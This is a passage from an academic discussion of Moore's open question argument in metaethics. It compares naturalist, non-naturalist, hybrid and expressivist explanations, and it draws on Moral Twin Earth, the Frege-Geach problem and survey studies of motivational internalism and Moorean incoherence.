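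The comparison with "knowledge" is the naturalist's best point, because few philosophers conclude that "knowledge" expresses an attitude just because it is hard to define. But the two words resist definition for different reasons. Definitions of knowledge often fail because people agree about a counterexample, for instance that someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. With "good", people can agree on every fact in an example and still disagree about the verdict, as the hedonist and her opponent did at the dying woman's bedside.

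Pigden also rebuilds Moore's argument on a weaker premise. If some competent speakers find it evident that two expressions differ in meaning, this is evidence, though not proof, that the meanings differ. Martin Luther, for example, would have thought it ridiculous to take the desires of fallen human beings as a guide to the good. Lewis replied that talk of human depravity is too general, and that a critic must describe something that ideal human beings would value wrongly. Pigden takes his example from science fiction, where human beings spread through the galaxy and ruin every planet they reach. It is conceivable that their extinction would be good, yet even ideal human beings would not settle on wanting it. This counts against Lewis's definition, but critics would have to find a new example for each new definition, so the argument can't rule out all such definitions in advance.

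### Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure's goodness seems doubtful

In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, writing as Hewitt (2008), argues that it is a conceptual truth that pleasant experiences are intrinsically good, the claim Moore's readers find easiest to doubt. In her view, intrinsic goodness is a felt quality that all pleasant experiences share, and people acquire the concept by feeling it, much as they acquire the concept of red by seeing red things.

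She thinks the question feels open because people answer a different one. "Good" can also mean good all things considered, which depends on consequences that nobody can work out from the concept. An ascetic who says pleasure is always bad may mean that something else always outweighs its goodness. People also judge the source of a pleasure instead of the pleasure itself. A torturer's enjoyment is evidence of a terrible disposition, and this stops us from attending to how the enjoyment feels. Finally, the word "pleasure" has different associations for different people, such as afternoons in a café or sermons on sin.

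On this view, the question should feel less open to anyone who attends only to how a pleasant experience feels and asks only whether it is intrinsically good. As a test, Hewitt considers the claim that all pleasant experiences are intrinsically and unqualifiedly bad, and she thinks most readers will suspect some incoherence in it. Gibbard would call the claim crazy but coherent, like the view of Philippa Foot's imaginary man who thinks that clasping one's hands is good for its own sake. Hewitt replies that if someone called pain unqualifiedly good, we would not merely disagree with him but would not know what he meant.

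Hewitt's explanation fits many ordinary doubts about pleasure, but the absurdity of "Pain is good" doesn't favour her theory over Gibbard's. Nearly everyone wants pleasure and hates pain, so both theories predict that the sentence will sound absurd. She grants that an expressivist can make sense of it as an expression of approval, but says that we have a second, richer concept of good on which it makes no sense. Some people will attend closely to a torturer's enjoyment and still think it bad in itself. Hewitt has to say that they are distracted or confused, although they may know as much about the feeling as she does.

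### Moral words on the model of "water"

For naturalists such as Richard Boyd and Peter Railton, the open question is no obstacle, because people find out what goodness is by inquiry. Sayre-McCord (1997) describes the model in *'Good' On Twin Earth*. People talked successfully about water long before they knew any chemistry, because their word stood for the liquid around them, whatever its nature turned out to be. Similarly, "good" might stand for whichever natural property causally regulates its use, meaning roughly that instances of the property explain why people apply the word as they do. The meaning of "good" would then leave the question open for everybody, but doubt about the answer should fade once inquiry has succeeded, as doubt that water is H2O has faded among people who know some chemistry.

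The American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons revived Moore's argument to attack this theory. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, call it "new wave moral semantics" and hold that it turns realists into relativists. They grant that two expressions can differ in meaning and stand for the same property. Their argument then runs:

1. Suppose we learn that H2O causally regulates our use of "water". Competent speakers will then treat "Is H2O water?" as closed.
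2. Suppose we learn that pleasure causally regulates our use of "good".
3. Competent speakers will still treat "Is pleasure good?" as open.
4. So "good" does not get its reference in the way that "water" does.

Horgan and Timmons support the third step with a thought experiment that resembles Hare's earlier missionary example. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there call it "water", but they mean something different by the word, so they don't contradict us when they deny that water is H2O. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" as we do, to recommend actions and to praise and blame each other. Our use of the word depends on whether an act maximises pleasure, and theirs on whether it conforms to certain socially accepted rules. Suppose we say it is right to break a promise to make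 people happier, and they say it is not. If "right" worked like "water", both sides would be speaking truly about different properties. But the two sides seem to disagree, and Horgan and Timmons conclude that the meaning of "right" comes from its role in guiding action. Brooks notes that the case can be adapted to Jackson's definition, because two communities might accept different platitudes even after ideal reflection.

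Sayre-McCord objects to the first step, arguing that understanding "water" does not by itself close the question. A competent speaker may doubt that causal regulation fixes the word's reference, because that claim is a philosophical hypothesis. Some survey evidence also suggests that English speakers treat such words less uniformly than Horgan and Timmons's argument requires.

Sayre-McCord's main reply is that "good" works like "water", except that we defer to science about which liquids are of the same kind and to moral theory about which acts are. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth mean the same by "good" if the same *moral* kind regulates both uses, even if its instances have nothing in common that a scientist would recognise. Utilitarians, egalitarians and followers of John Rawls apply "just" by different criteria, but we take them to hold rival views about justice because we think they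 are all responding to examples of it. Sayre-McCord expects a consistent hedonist to say that if pleasure plays no part in regulating the word on Twin Earth, its speakers are not talking about goodness. He thinks anyone who finds this hard to accept will tend to doubt hedonism too.

Sayre-McCord's theory predicts that the question will feel open for as long as moral theory remains in dispute, which is what we observe. But it loses the appeal of the comparison with water, because no inquiry outside ethics can now close the question. He says that moral words stand for "normatively significant kinds", and people can dispute which kinds are significant just as they dispute what is good. An expressivist will say that to call a kind significant is to adopt an attitude towards it. Sayre-McCord's theory describes the openness accurately but does not rule out this rival explanation.

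Other naturalists keep the original theory and question the lesson of the thought experiment. Brooks argues that we can disagree with the twins even if our claims are consistent with theirs, or else that we can explain away the impression of disagreement. Elliott and Isserow likewise argue that disagreement between communities raises no special difficulty for naturalists who rely on definitions. These replies concern only what the words mean. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who has both communities' knowledge, and so knows what is right in each community's sense. She must still ask which to consult in deciding what to do. Naturalists can accept this, because they set out to explain only why the question is open by meaning, and the visitor's question is open in practice. But if people are asking the visitor's question when they wonder whether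 something is good, naturalists have explained the wrong kind of openness.

### Moore's property once more

Moore's own theory and expressivism both predict that the question will always be open, for every description and every speaker, so Moore's observation alone can't decide between them, though Moral Twin Earth might. Moore would say that our word "right" and the twins' word stand for the same non-natural property, and Brooks asks what makes this so. Moore can't answer that the twins, like us, are moved to do what they call right and feel guilty when they fail, because on his view judging an act right is only believing that it has the property, and such a belief need not move anyone. So he can't rule out that the twins are immoralists who use "right" for wrongness and eagerly pursue it. The expressivist can appeal directly to the role the two words share.

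Moore also defined "right", roughly, as "productive of the most good", and Brooks points out that this definition fails Moore's own test. People who think some acts are wrong whatever their results understand both terms but still ask whether it is always right to produce the most good. Russell raised this objection, and Moore conceded it. The same kind of question arises for the currently popular proposal that good things are those with features that give us reasons to favour them.

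This is awkward for expressivists as well as for Moore. Both "right" and "good" are evaluative, so a gap between describing and evaluating can't explain why the question stays open. Expressivists can say that the two words express different attitudes, since someone may welcome the results of an act but still oppose doing it. But the example shows that questions can feel open for more than one reason, so the feeling alone doesn't reliably show that one side of the question is factual and the other is not.

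### Describing and expressing at once

Hybrid theories hold that a moral sentence expresses both a belief and a desire-like attitude. David Copp, Daniel Boisvert and Michael Ridge have each defended a version. Copp and Boisvert compare moral words to ethnic insults, which pick out a group and also express contempt for it. On a simple hybrid theory, "Stealing is wrong" might express the belief that stealing harms people and the desire not to do what harms people. This theory seems to explain Moore's observation easily, because someone can believe that stealing harms people without having the desire, and so without thinking stealing wrong.

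Schroeder (2009), in *Hybrid Expressivism*, argues that this explanation is too quick. Hybrid theorists hope to explain ordinary moral reasoning more easily than expressivists can. To do so, they need every sentence containing "wrong" to express the same desire, including "Lying is wrong", "Stealing is not wrong" and "If lying is wrong, stealing is wrong". Anyone with any opinion about what is wrong therefore already has the desire. When such a person wonders whether it is wrong to harm people, lacking the desire can't be what leaves the question open. The only gap left is one that any cognitivist can describe, like that between "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both name Venus though people may not realise it.

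Schroeder finds one phenomenon that a hybrid theory might explain better. If Max believes that stealing harms people, we can still ask whether he believes that it is wrong. But if he believes that it is wrong, it seems less open whether he believes that it has whatever feature "wrong" describes. A hybrid theorist can say that believing stealing harms people leaves open what Max desires, while believing it is wrong already includes believing that it has the feature. The asymmetry is weak when the feature is harm, since people often call harmless acts wrong, but the theorist can reply that harm is a poor example.

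The explanation works only if "Max believes that stealing is wrong" attributes the desire to Max. Insults and swear words don't work this way. If George Bush reports that Bill Clinton says the damn Republicans should be less partisan, the irritation is Bush's. Schroeder suggests "but" as a better model, because "Marv said that Shaq is huge but agile" seems to attribute the contrast between size and agility to Marv. Hybrid theorists still have to show that "wrong" works like "but" in this respect.

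### What surveys of ordinary speakers found

If "Max believes that stealing is wrong" did attribute the desire to Max, a hybrid theory could make motivational internalism true because of what the words mean, as many expressivists also want to do. In several surveys, researchers have tested whether ordinary speakers accept internalism by describing an amoralist, who calls an act wrong but has no inclination to avoid it, and asking whether this person really makes a moral judgment.

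Shaun Nichols asked 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who says that he knows hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Of these, 85 per cent said that John really understands that it is wrong. When Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, put the same text to 93 people recruited online, only 48 per cent agreed. They then wrote a more careful story about Anna, who must choose between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong" but has not even the slightest impulse to take it. In one version she lacks compassion. In another she calls acts wrong only because most people in her society do. Groups of 75 to 88 people each answered one question, and the proportions who said yes were:

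| Anna's case | "Understands" that it is wrong | "Believes" that it is wrong | "Herself thinks" that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks compassion | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| Follows other people's usage | 51% | 45% | 20% |

The answers depend heavily on the verb. Nearly half of respondents were willing to say that Anna believes the act is wrong even when she was only repeating other people's classifications, so answers about belief may not show whether people think she makes a moral judgment of her own.

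An earlier survey by two members of the same team, Strandberg and Björklund's *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, points the other way. It gave 176 people, nearly all students, stories about a woman who watches a television programme about a famine and is not motivated at all to give money. Asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give, 76 per cent said yes. The figure was 79 per cent both when the story described her as mentally healthy and when it described her as depressed, but 42 per cent when it described her as a psychopath. The later team suggests that some participants may have taken "could" to be about how likely this was, not whether it was possible at all.

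*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* distinguishes thick from thin belief in ordinary thinking about the mind, and argues that the dispute between internalists and their opponents comes from this ambiguity. Professional philosophers are divided almost as evenly as the public. Of 102 metaethicists in another survey, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 rejected or leaned against it.

Lay judgments matter here because Moore's premise concerns what competent speakers can ask without misunderstanding, and philosophers with a theory to defend may hear what they expect. But these surveys tested internalism, which is a different claim from Moore's. Hopster reports a further objection, that questionnaires are a poor way to examine what people would accept on reflection. An expressivist could rely on this objection and say that the link with motivation is part of the meaning even though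 half the public misses it. But Lewis argues in the same way, and if meanings can be that hard to see, "good" might have a hidden definition after all.

### Where a hybrid theory and expressivism come apart

Both theories can accept internalism, so the surveys don't help us choose between them. Moral Twin Earth helps only a little more. A hybrid theorist can say that we disagree with the twins because we are against acts that reduce pleasure and they are against acts that break their rules. Stevenson's couple disagreed in the same way about how to spend the evening. The theorist must add that the two communities mean different things by "wrong", which sounds odd but is not obviously false.

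The two theories differ more sharply about a person who already has moral opinions and knows what her own moral words describe. Suppose a magistrate thinks stealing and perjury are wrong, and a hybrid theorist convinces her that the descriptive part of "wrong" is "harmful to people". She then considers a shopkeeper who honestly undercuts a rival and puts him out of business. She knows the rival was harmed, and asks whether the shopkeeper acted wrongly. According to the hybrid theory, she has the belief and the desire and knows that together they make up the judgment, so she should have nothing left to ask. An expressivist says she is asking whether to be against what the shopkeeper did, and can still decide that she isn't. Most people would probably say that her question stays open, which would favour expressivism over the hybrid theory. But the hybrid theorist can reply that she has only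 discovered that "harmful" was the wrong description, and that with the right one she would have nothing left to ask.

This test doesn't rule out Ridge's version, because in it the attitude determines the description. For example, someone who approves of serrated knives and says "That knife is good" expresses this approval and the belief that the knife is serrated. The magistrate could then be wondering what to approve of, just as an expressivist says. But Schroeder objects that, on Ridge's theory, a speaker who accepts the premises of a simple moral argument and denies its conclusion is irrational only if she knows that every sentence containing "wrong" expresses the same attitude. Blackburn and Gibbard have denied throughout their careers that these sentences all express the same attitude, yet they would still be irrational to think that stealing is both wrong and not wrong.

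## Objections to the expressivist explanation

Expressivists explain moral words by the attitudes people express when they make moral judgments. But Moore's observation is about someone who sincerely asks "Is it good?" and has not yet made a judgment. She expresses no approval, so expressivists have to say what state of mind she is in. This is a case of the embedding problem, the difficulty of saying what moral words mean in questions, conditionals and negations, where nobody is expressing the attitude that supposedly gives the words their meaning.

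### Wondering without approving

In *Moral Arguments and the Frege-Geach problem*, D'Aversa (2018) traces the problem to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who held that "London is the capital of England" and "Is London the capital of England?" have the same content. One speaker asserts it and the other asks about it. In 1965 the British philosopher Peter Geach turned this point against the expressivists of his day, with the following argument:

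1. If tormenting the cat is bad, so is getting your little brother to torment it.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The argument is valid only if "tormenting the cat is bad" means the same in both premises. But someone who enjoys tormenting cats and sees nothing wrong with it can accept the conditional premise, so the words don't express disapproval there. A cognitivist can explain how the meaning stays the same, because she thinks both premises contain the same claim, whether or not the speaker asserts it. On this view, someone who wonders "Is tormenting the cat bad?" is wondering whether that claim is true, and neither believes nor disbelieves it yet. An expressivist needs a substitute for the claim. Without one, she can explain why the answer "Yes, it's bad" is not a description, but she can't explain what was being asked.

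Hare divided a sentence into a *phrastic*, which represents a possible state of affairs, and a *neustic*, which marks what the speaker is doing with it. "You are going to shut the door" and "Shut the door" share a phrastic, but the first is a statement and the second a command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this division to show why evaluative questions are a problem for expressivists. Suppose that "good" belongs to the neustic. A question needs its own neustic. If the question's neustic replaces the evaluative one, "Is it good that the door is shut?" becomes "Is the door shut?" If the speaker keeps both, the expressivist has to explain what the combination means.

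Hare's explanation is that the speaker is asking whether to commend the thing. This makes "Is it good?" resemble "Shall I go?", which nobody mistakes for a request for a prediction. It is a good answer as far as it goes, but it identifies the question by two possible answers, commending and not commending, and "not" can mean more than one thing here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* brings this out with three descriptions of a man called Fred. Applied to eating meat, they are:

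1. Fred does not think that eating meat is wrong.
2. Fred thinks that not eating meat is wrong.
3. Fred thinks that eating meat is not wrong.

If Fred is still wondering whether eating meat is wrong, he doesn't think that it is wrong. He must have reached a verdict to think that it is not wrong. But if thinking something wrong is just disapproving of it, "not" can go in only two places. Fred may not disapprove of eating meat, or he may disapprove of not eating it. Neither is the same as thinking that eating meat is not wrong. A simple expressivist therefore can't distinguish someone who is wondering whether eating meat is wrong from someone who has decided that it isn't, since neither disapproves of it.

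Blackburn responded to Geach's argument by appealing to attitudes towards attitudes. In *Spreading the Word*, he says that a person who accepts the first premise approves of letting disapproval of tormenting the cat lead to disapproval of getting one's brother to do it. If she approves of this and disapproves of tormenting the cat, but doesn't mind getting her brother to do it, she has what he calls "a fractured sensibility". The same approach suggests an account of wondering, similar to Blackburn's account of moral error. A person wondering about eating meat has not settled on a response and is looking for one she would approve of having. This fits what people do when they wonder, such as finding out more, imagining themselves in someone else's place and consulting people whose judgment they respect.

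Critics, among them Mark van Roojen, object that a clash of attitudes, which Blackburn calls a fractured sensibility, is not a contradiction. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is self-defeating to say, but both halves could be true. "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat is not wrong" can't both be true, and a person who wonders which to accept knows that one answer excludes the other. A clash of attitudes seems to be a weaker kind of conflict than this.

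Gibbard's account, which represents a state of mind as a set of pairs of worlds and complete plans, better distinguishes being undecided from judging that either option would be all right. Ruth, who promised to help a friend move house on the day of a concert, knows that the friend's brothers are coming to help. While she is undecided, some of the plans she has not ruled out require her to keep the promise and others require her to break it. If she had concluded that either would be all right, every remaining plan would permit both. "Is keeping my promise the thing to do?" is open for her as long as the remaining plans differ on the answer, just as "Are the brothers coming?" was open as long as the remaining worlds differed on whether they were.

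The sets represent the difference between indecision and indifference, but they don't explain what makes one set the right one for Ruth. In either state she intends neither to keep the promise nor to break it. In *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, Schroeder (2008) argues that Gibbard has not solved the problem. James Dreier suggested looking for the difference in people's preferences, and there does seem to be one. If a shopper is indifferent between two identical tins of soup, taking a penny off one will lead her to choose it. If Ruth can't decide between her friend and the band, the offer of a free drink at the concert won't settle the matter. But people can also think that two acts are equally permissible and strongly prefer one of them. Ruth might think it perfectly all right to go to either and still long to hear the band. The preferences would have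 to be of a special moral kind, which brings back Smith's question about which attitudes are the moral ones.

Schroeder's own solution gives the attitude more structure. Suppose that to think an act wrong is to be in favour of *blaming* people for it. There are then three places for "not":

| What is true of Fred | His state of mind |
|---|---|
| He does not think that eating meat is wrong | He is not in favour of blaming people for eating meat |
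| He thinks that not eating meat is wrong | He is in favour of blaming people for not eating meat |
| He thinks that eating meat is not wrong | He is in favour of not blaming people for eating meat |

A person who is wondering favours neither blaming nor not blaming. Someone who favoured both would be inconsistent in the same way as someone who intends to spend all of Saturday in Leeds and all of it in Lisbon. This is a more familiar kind of inconsistency than a fractured sensibility. D'Aversa reports that Schroeder built the most defensible expressivist theory he could along these lines, then argued that it fails as a theory of moral language.

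People who wonder whether something is good can also be more or less sure that it is. Michael Smith argued that expressivists cannot account for this. If the strength of a moral attitude reflects how much the matter is worth, and its stability reflects how easily new information would change it, desires have no other feature to reflect how certain the person is. Yet someone may be almost certain that it is slightly wrong to take a hotel towel, and very unsure whether it is gravely wrong to eat meat. An expressivist who uses Gibbard's model could give the remaining plans different weights, as we give probabilities to worlds, but would then have to explain what giving a plan more weight means without calling it a degree of belief that the plan is correct.

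Expressivists can say what a person is doing when she asks whether something is good, as Moore's observation requires. She is undecided about what to favour, which is a familiar state of mind and differs from being ignorant of a fact. But expressivists have not shown that this state, and the verdicts that end it, behave as moral judgments do in every kind of sentence. Cognitivists get that result without special effort, which is an advantage of their view.

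### "I approve of it, but is it good?"

Ayer used a version of Moore's test to reject the view that "good" reports the speaker's approval. A father who notices that he approves of his daughter's ruthlessness in business can still ask himself whether it is good. If he were asking whether he approves of it, he would already know the answer.

The father's question may seem to be a problem for expressivists too. If calling a thing good expresses approval, how can a person who knows that he approves still have something to ask? Expressivists can answer by comparing approval with belief. Russell, whose early definition of "good" had been Moore's target, later became an expressivist. *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* (Woods 2014) quotes a passage in which he contrasts "All Chinese are Buddhists" with "I believe that all Chinese are Buddhists". One Chinese Christian would refute the first, but only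 evidence about the speaker's mind could refute the second. Russell thought that, in the same way, a philosopher who says "Beauty is good" may be expressing a wish that everybody loved the beautiful without stating that he has this wish.

A man who has heard a noise on the roof might well ask, "I believe that it is raining, but is it raining?" and go to the window. Nobody concludes from this that "It is raining" doesn't express a belief. He is asking whether to go on believing what he believes, just as the father is asking whether to go on approving of what he approves of. So an expressivist should expect the father's question to be open. This reply assumes, however, that moral judgments express approval in the way that ordinary statements express beliefs, and Woods quotes Russell to attack that assumption.

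### Whether "She judges it good" is open too

A critic can also apply Moore's test to the judge instead of the thing judged. Expressivists say that judging something good is being in a certain state of mind, S. For any S that we can describe without moral words, the question "She is in state S, but does she judge it good?" seems to be open. It is open when S is an addict's craving or a football fan's fierce loyalty, and it is still open when the description is more refined. If the test shows that "good" is not descriptive, it seems to show that "judges it good" is not descriptive either. The expressivist can't escape this objection by describing S as the state of believing the thing good, because that would make the explanation uninformative, as Gibbard says in an interview with Richard Marshall.

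The expressivist might reply that she is offering a theory of which state of mind "judges it good" refers to, not a definition of the phrase, and that people can understand the words without knowing the theory, as they can understand "water" without knowing any chemistry. This is reasonable, but the naturalist says the same about "good". The usual answer to the naturalist is that people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a thing is good. But people who agree on every fact about someone's mind may also disagree about what she judges. Anna, in the survey stories, classifies an act as morally wrong and has no impulse to avoid it. Two philosophers can know all this about her and still dispute whether she really judges the act to be wrong.

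Gibbard accepts the result and builds on it. In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), he argues that the concept of meaning is itself normative, and that Moore-like arguments will defeat purely scientific definitions of "means", just as they defeat definitions of "good". He was struck by a remark in Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein that if I mean addition by the plus sign and someone asks me for 68 + 57, the point is that I *should* answer "125", not that I *will*.

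Gibbard applies this to translation. Roughly, Pierre's sentence "La neige est blanche" means the same as my "Snow is white" if, whatever the evidence, he ought to accept his sentence just when I ought to accept mine. For Gibbard, to ask which sentences we ought to accept is to ask which sentences to accept, and this is a planning question in his broad sense. One of his examples is a dispute over what nineteenth-century physicists meant by "mass", which their habits of using the word may not settle. Gibbard thinks the dispute is partly about which sentences to accept if one is such a physicist and ought, given one's evidence, to accept the substance of Einstein's special theory of relativity.

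We can extend this from words to judgments. When we say that someone means *good* by a word, or that she is thinking that a thing is good, we are partly saying which sentences or thoughts to accept in her position. No psychological description means the same as that, so "She is in state S, but does she judge it good?" is open because of what it means, for the same reason as Moore's question. The two philosophers who argue about Anna may be disagreeing about how to use the words "judges it wrong".

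This solution makes the claim that "good" expresses a plan a normative one, since it is a claim about what a word means, so someone could know everything about how people speak and think without accepting it. Gibbard can say that a word's meaning consists in facts about its use, just as being good consists in having natural features, so scientists still have plenty to study. He also concedes that he has no decisive argument against a scientific analysis of meaning, and that a deliberate redefinition might prove more fruitful. Expressivists who don't want to follow him have to grant that openness alone never refutes an identity, and argue for what was always their most defensible position, that their explanation of Moore's observation is better than the naturalist's.

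### From the verdict back to the facts

Hare and several later philosophers gave moral words a meaning with an evaluative part and a descriptive part. This creates a difficulty because Moore's question can be asked in both directions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* (2012) gives both versions for any proposed definition D: "I know it is D, but is it good?" and "I know it is good, but is it D?"

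If "good" both commends a strawberry and describes it as sweet, as in Hare's example, the commending part explains why "It is sweet" does not entail "It is good". But the descriptive part should make "It is good" entail "It is sweet". Yet a customer who is told that the strawberries are good can ask whether they are sweet without misunderstanding anything, and the question is sensible if the grower prefers them small and pale. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that competent speakers wonder about inferences in this direction as readily as in the other. Either this openness shows that there is no entailment, in which case "good" has no descriptive part, or it doesn't, in which case openness can't be evidence for the commending part either.

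Hare's best reply is to loosen the descriptive part. If I know that you are a utilitarian, you can inform me that an act produces the most happiness by telling me that it is right, but someone who doesn't know your standards can't infer this. The customer's question is open because she is unsure what the grower likes. "Descriptive meaning" is then a misleading name for what a listener can work out, since the word itself doesn't guarantee it. But the reply implies that such questions should seem closed when a word's descriptive meaning is fixed, and this seems correct. Hare thought that "industrious" has a fairly fixed descriptive meaning, and nobody who understands it asks "She is industrious, but does she work hard?"

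Philosophers who give "wrong" the same descriptive content for every speaker, as David Copp and Daniel Boisvert do, can't give this reply. If the word always describes an act as having feature K, the answer to "Stealing is wrong, but is it K?" must be "yes". Yet that question looks open for every candidate K. Copp and Boisvert can say that speakers don't recognise K under that description. But then the original question, "Stealing is K, but is it wrong?", could be open for the same reason, and the expressive part of their theory wouldn't be needed to explain it. Schroeder's argument about hybrid theories reached much the same conclusion.

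Michael Ridge's version does better because it lets the speaker's own attitude determine what she describes. "That knife is good, but is it serrated?" is open for any listener who doesn't know whether the speaker approves of serrated knives. It should sound odd only when the speaker approves of knives for being serrated and for nothing else, and it does sound odd coming from her.

Gibbard avoids the difficulty because he gives "the thing to do" no descriptive part. His model predicts that the question will be open in both directions. In Ruth's tables, the judgment that keeping the promise is the thing to do covers the promise plan in world 2, where the brothers are coming and breaking the promise would give the most pleasure. So the judgment does not entail that keeping the promise gives the most pleasure. That description does not entail the judgment either. The objection is strong against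 a fixed descriptive part in the meaning of "good" or "wrong", but it does not affect pure expressivism.

### "Wrong, but I don't disapprove of it"

Woods's objection applies to pure expressivists as well. It starts from another of Moore's observations, that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly say it. The usual explanation is that stating something commits the speaker to believing it, and the second half of the remark withdraws that commitment. If moral judgments express disapproval in the same way that statements express beliefs, "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should be just as incoherent.

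Woods checks that the incoherence doesn't depend on stating facts. "Go Red Sox! I don't support the Red Sox" is incoherent, and so is cheering for a plan to drink a lot of beer tonight and then denying that you approve of it. Russell's wish is also incoherent if the speaker adds that he doesn't have it. But Woods finds nothing incoherent in "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it", or even in "Murder is wrong, but I'm in favour of doing it." He says we wouldn't let the speaker look after our children, but we would understand what the speaker meant. By contrast, "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong" is as incoherent as the remark about rain.

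If Woods is right, an expressivist has to give up the comparison with belief, and with it the standard account of how a person can express approval without reporting it. He suggests that calling an act wrong merely leads listeners to expect the speaker to disapprove of it, because most people who call things wrong disapprove of them.

Hare had an answer to cases like these long before Woods raised them. A person may use "wrong" in what Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, alluding to other people's value judgments without making one. A teenager from a strict home who says "I know it's wrong to dance on Sundays" may mean only that her parents call it wrong. Similarly, "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" may make sense to us because we hear it as "Murder is what people call wrong". Woods disagrees, because nothing in the remark invites this reading. Besides, we can hear "delicious"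 in the same way, and "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" is still incoherent. If the availability of such a reading were enough, "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong" should make sense too.

Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023) tested the disagreement in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*. They asked English speakers online whether sentences made sense, and compared remarks about the speaker ("but I don't disapprove of it") with the same remarks about somebody else ("but Bill doesn't disapprove of it"). The sentences covered murder, volunteering, eating meat and "what she did", so that people's horror of murder would not determine the results.

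In the first main study, people accepted the first-person remarks about disapproval less often than the third-person ones, but about as often as they rejected them. The gap between first and third person was smaller than the one for "I don't think that it is wrong". Adding "under any circumstance", to rule out the thought that murder is only usually wrong, did not detectably change the gap. But in another study the researchers added "that's my opinion", to exclude the inverted-commas reading, and the gap grew. People now rejected "Murder is wrong, that's my opinion, but I don't disapprove of it" more often than not.

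Soria-Ruiz and Franzén also answer Woods's points against Hare. "Murder is wrong, but I don't think that it is wrong" contains "wrong" twice, and listeners can't easily take a word in two senses in the same sentence. The same is true of "Mary is tall, but I don't think she is tall." On the broccoli example, they suspect that we attribute moral opinions to a whole society more readily than tastes. We easily hear "Around here, eating pork is wrong" as a report of local opinion, but not "Around here, pork is delicious."

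They also doubt that the disapproval is something listeners merely expect. A speaker can usually cancel that kind of suggestion without awkwardness, as in "Marcin ate some of the cookies, in fact he ate all of them", but disapproval is harder to cancel. Disapproval also behaves like belief in conditionals, since a sentence can sensibly begin "If murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it", just as it can begin "If it's raining and I don't believe that it is".

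These results are more favourable to expressivists than Woods expected, but they don't show that the comparison with belief is right. Even when "that's my opinion" was added, participants found it less odd to deny disapproval than to deny belief. The researchers also excluded people who did not find Moore's own sentences odd, which left 48 of the 80 recruits in the first main study, so the answers come from people who notice this kind of oddness. They also tested only the words "wrong" and "disapprove".

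"Disapprove" may be a poor name for the attitude that, according to expressivists, moral claims express. Richard Joyce found that it is paradoxical to call something wrong and deny that one subscribes to any standard that rules it out. Woods replies that in everyday speech such a denial is hard to distinguish from "I don't believe it is wrong". This fits Gibbard's view that the two are nearly equivalent. But Woods adds that if people use moral language to share and coordinate their attitudes, as Blackburn says they do, they should have an ordinary, non-moral word for the attitude. Expressivists have not found one that makes the denial fully paradoxical.

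### Amoralists

An amoralist is someone who sincerely says "It's wrong, but I don't disapprove of it." Hare's reading is that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. This fits some amoralists well, but cognitivists such as David Brink have argued that it does not cover every case. When people were surveyed about Anna, few said that she herself thinks the act wrong if she was only following other people's usage, but about half said so if she merely lacked compassion. Many people evidently accept that someone can make a moral judgment of her own and not care.

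Joyce suggested instead that an amoralist's words might express an attitude she doesn't have, just as "I apologise" conventionally expresses regret even when the speaker feels none. This works for what people say, but people also make moral judgments silently. We wouldn't say that a man who felt nothing was sorry, however often he had apologised, so by the same comparison we shouldn't say that the silent amoralist thinks the act wrong.

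Many philosophers have responded by weakening motivational internalism, so that it links moral judgment to motivation only in rational people. Expressivists can't easily adopt this version, because if making the judgment *is* having the attitude, then irrational people who make the judgment must have the attitude too. Hare's story of the missionary supports a link that suits expressivists better, on which a word means what "good" means only if speakers of the language normally use it to guide their choices. An individual may then use the word with its ordinary meaning without being motivated.

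This weaker link allows for amoralists, but it also weakens the explanation of Moore's question, because amoralists can wonder too. A burglar with no intention of stopping may be curious whether it is wrong to steal from the very rich. The meaning of "wrong" leaves his question open, as it does for anyone else, but he is not deciding what to do. The expressivist can say that he is working out what to be against without going on to be against it, as a person can work out the best move in a game he isn't playing. This description is coherent, but his question is about what to be against because of how other people use the word "wrong", not because of anything he is undecided about himself.

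## What stays open for someone who knows every fact

Hare, Blackburn and Gibbard all think that the meaning of "good" would leave the question "Is it good?" open even for someone who knew every natural fact, including what everybody wants and feels, and never made a mistake in logic. Moore would agree, because she might still fail to notice the non-natural property that he thought "good" refers to. But the three expressivists disagree about how much freedom she has in answering. Gibbard thinks that many different answers would be consistent. Hare came to think that only one answer was available to anybody who seriously asked a moral question. Blackburn thinks that whether her knowledge has improved her judgment is itself something she has to judge.

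### The father at the river

In his 2006 lectures, Gibbard describes a father on the bank of a river where two canoes have capsized. He can rescue his daughter, who was in the far canoe, or two children of strangers, who are nearer, but he can't do both. What ought he to do? Gibbard contrasts this with a question for psychologists: what would I judge that he ought to do, if I were in ideal conditions for judging? Such conditions might include taking in all the relevant information vividly, and being alert, engaged and dispassionate. The psychological question has a factual answer, and our reasoner knows it. Suppose the answer is that I would judge that he ought to rescue his daughter. Then I can argue:

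1. In these conditions, I would judge that he ought to rescue his daughter.
2. Judgments made in these conditions are ones to trust.
3. So he ought to rescue his daughter.

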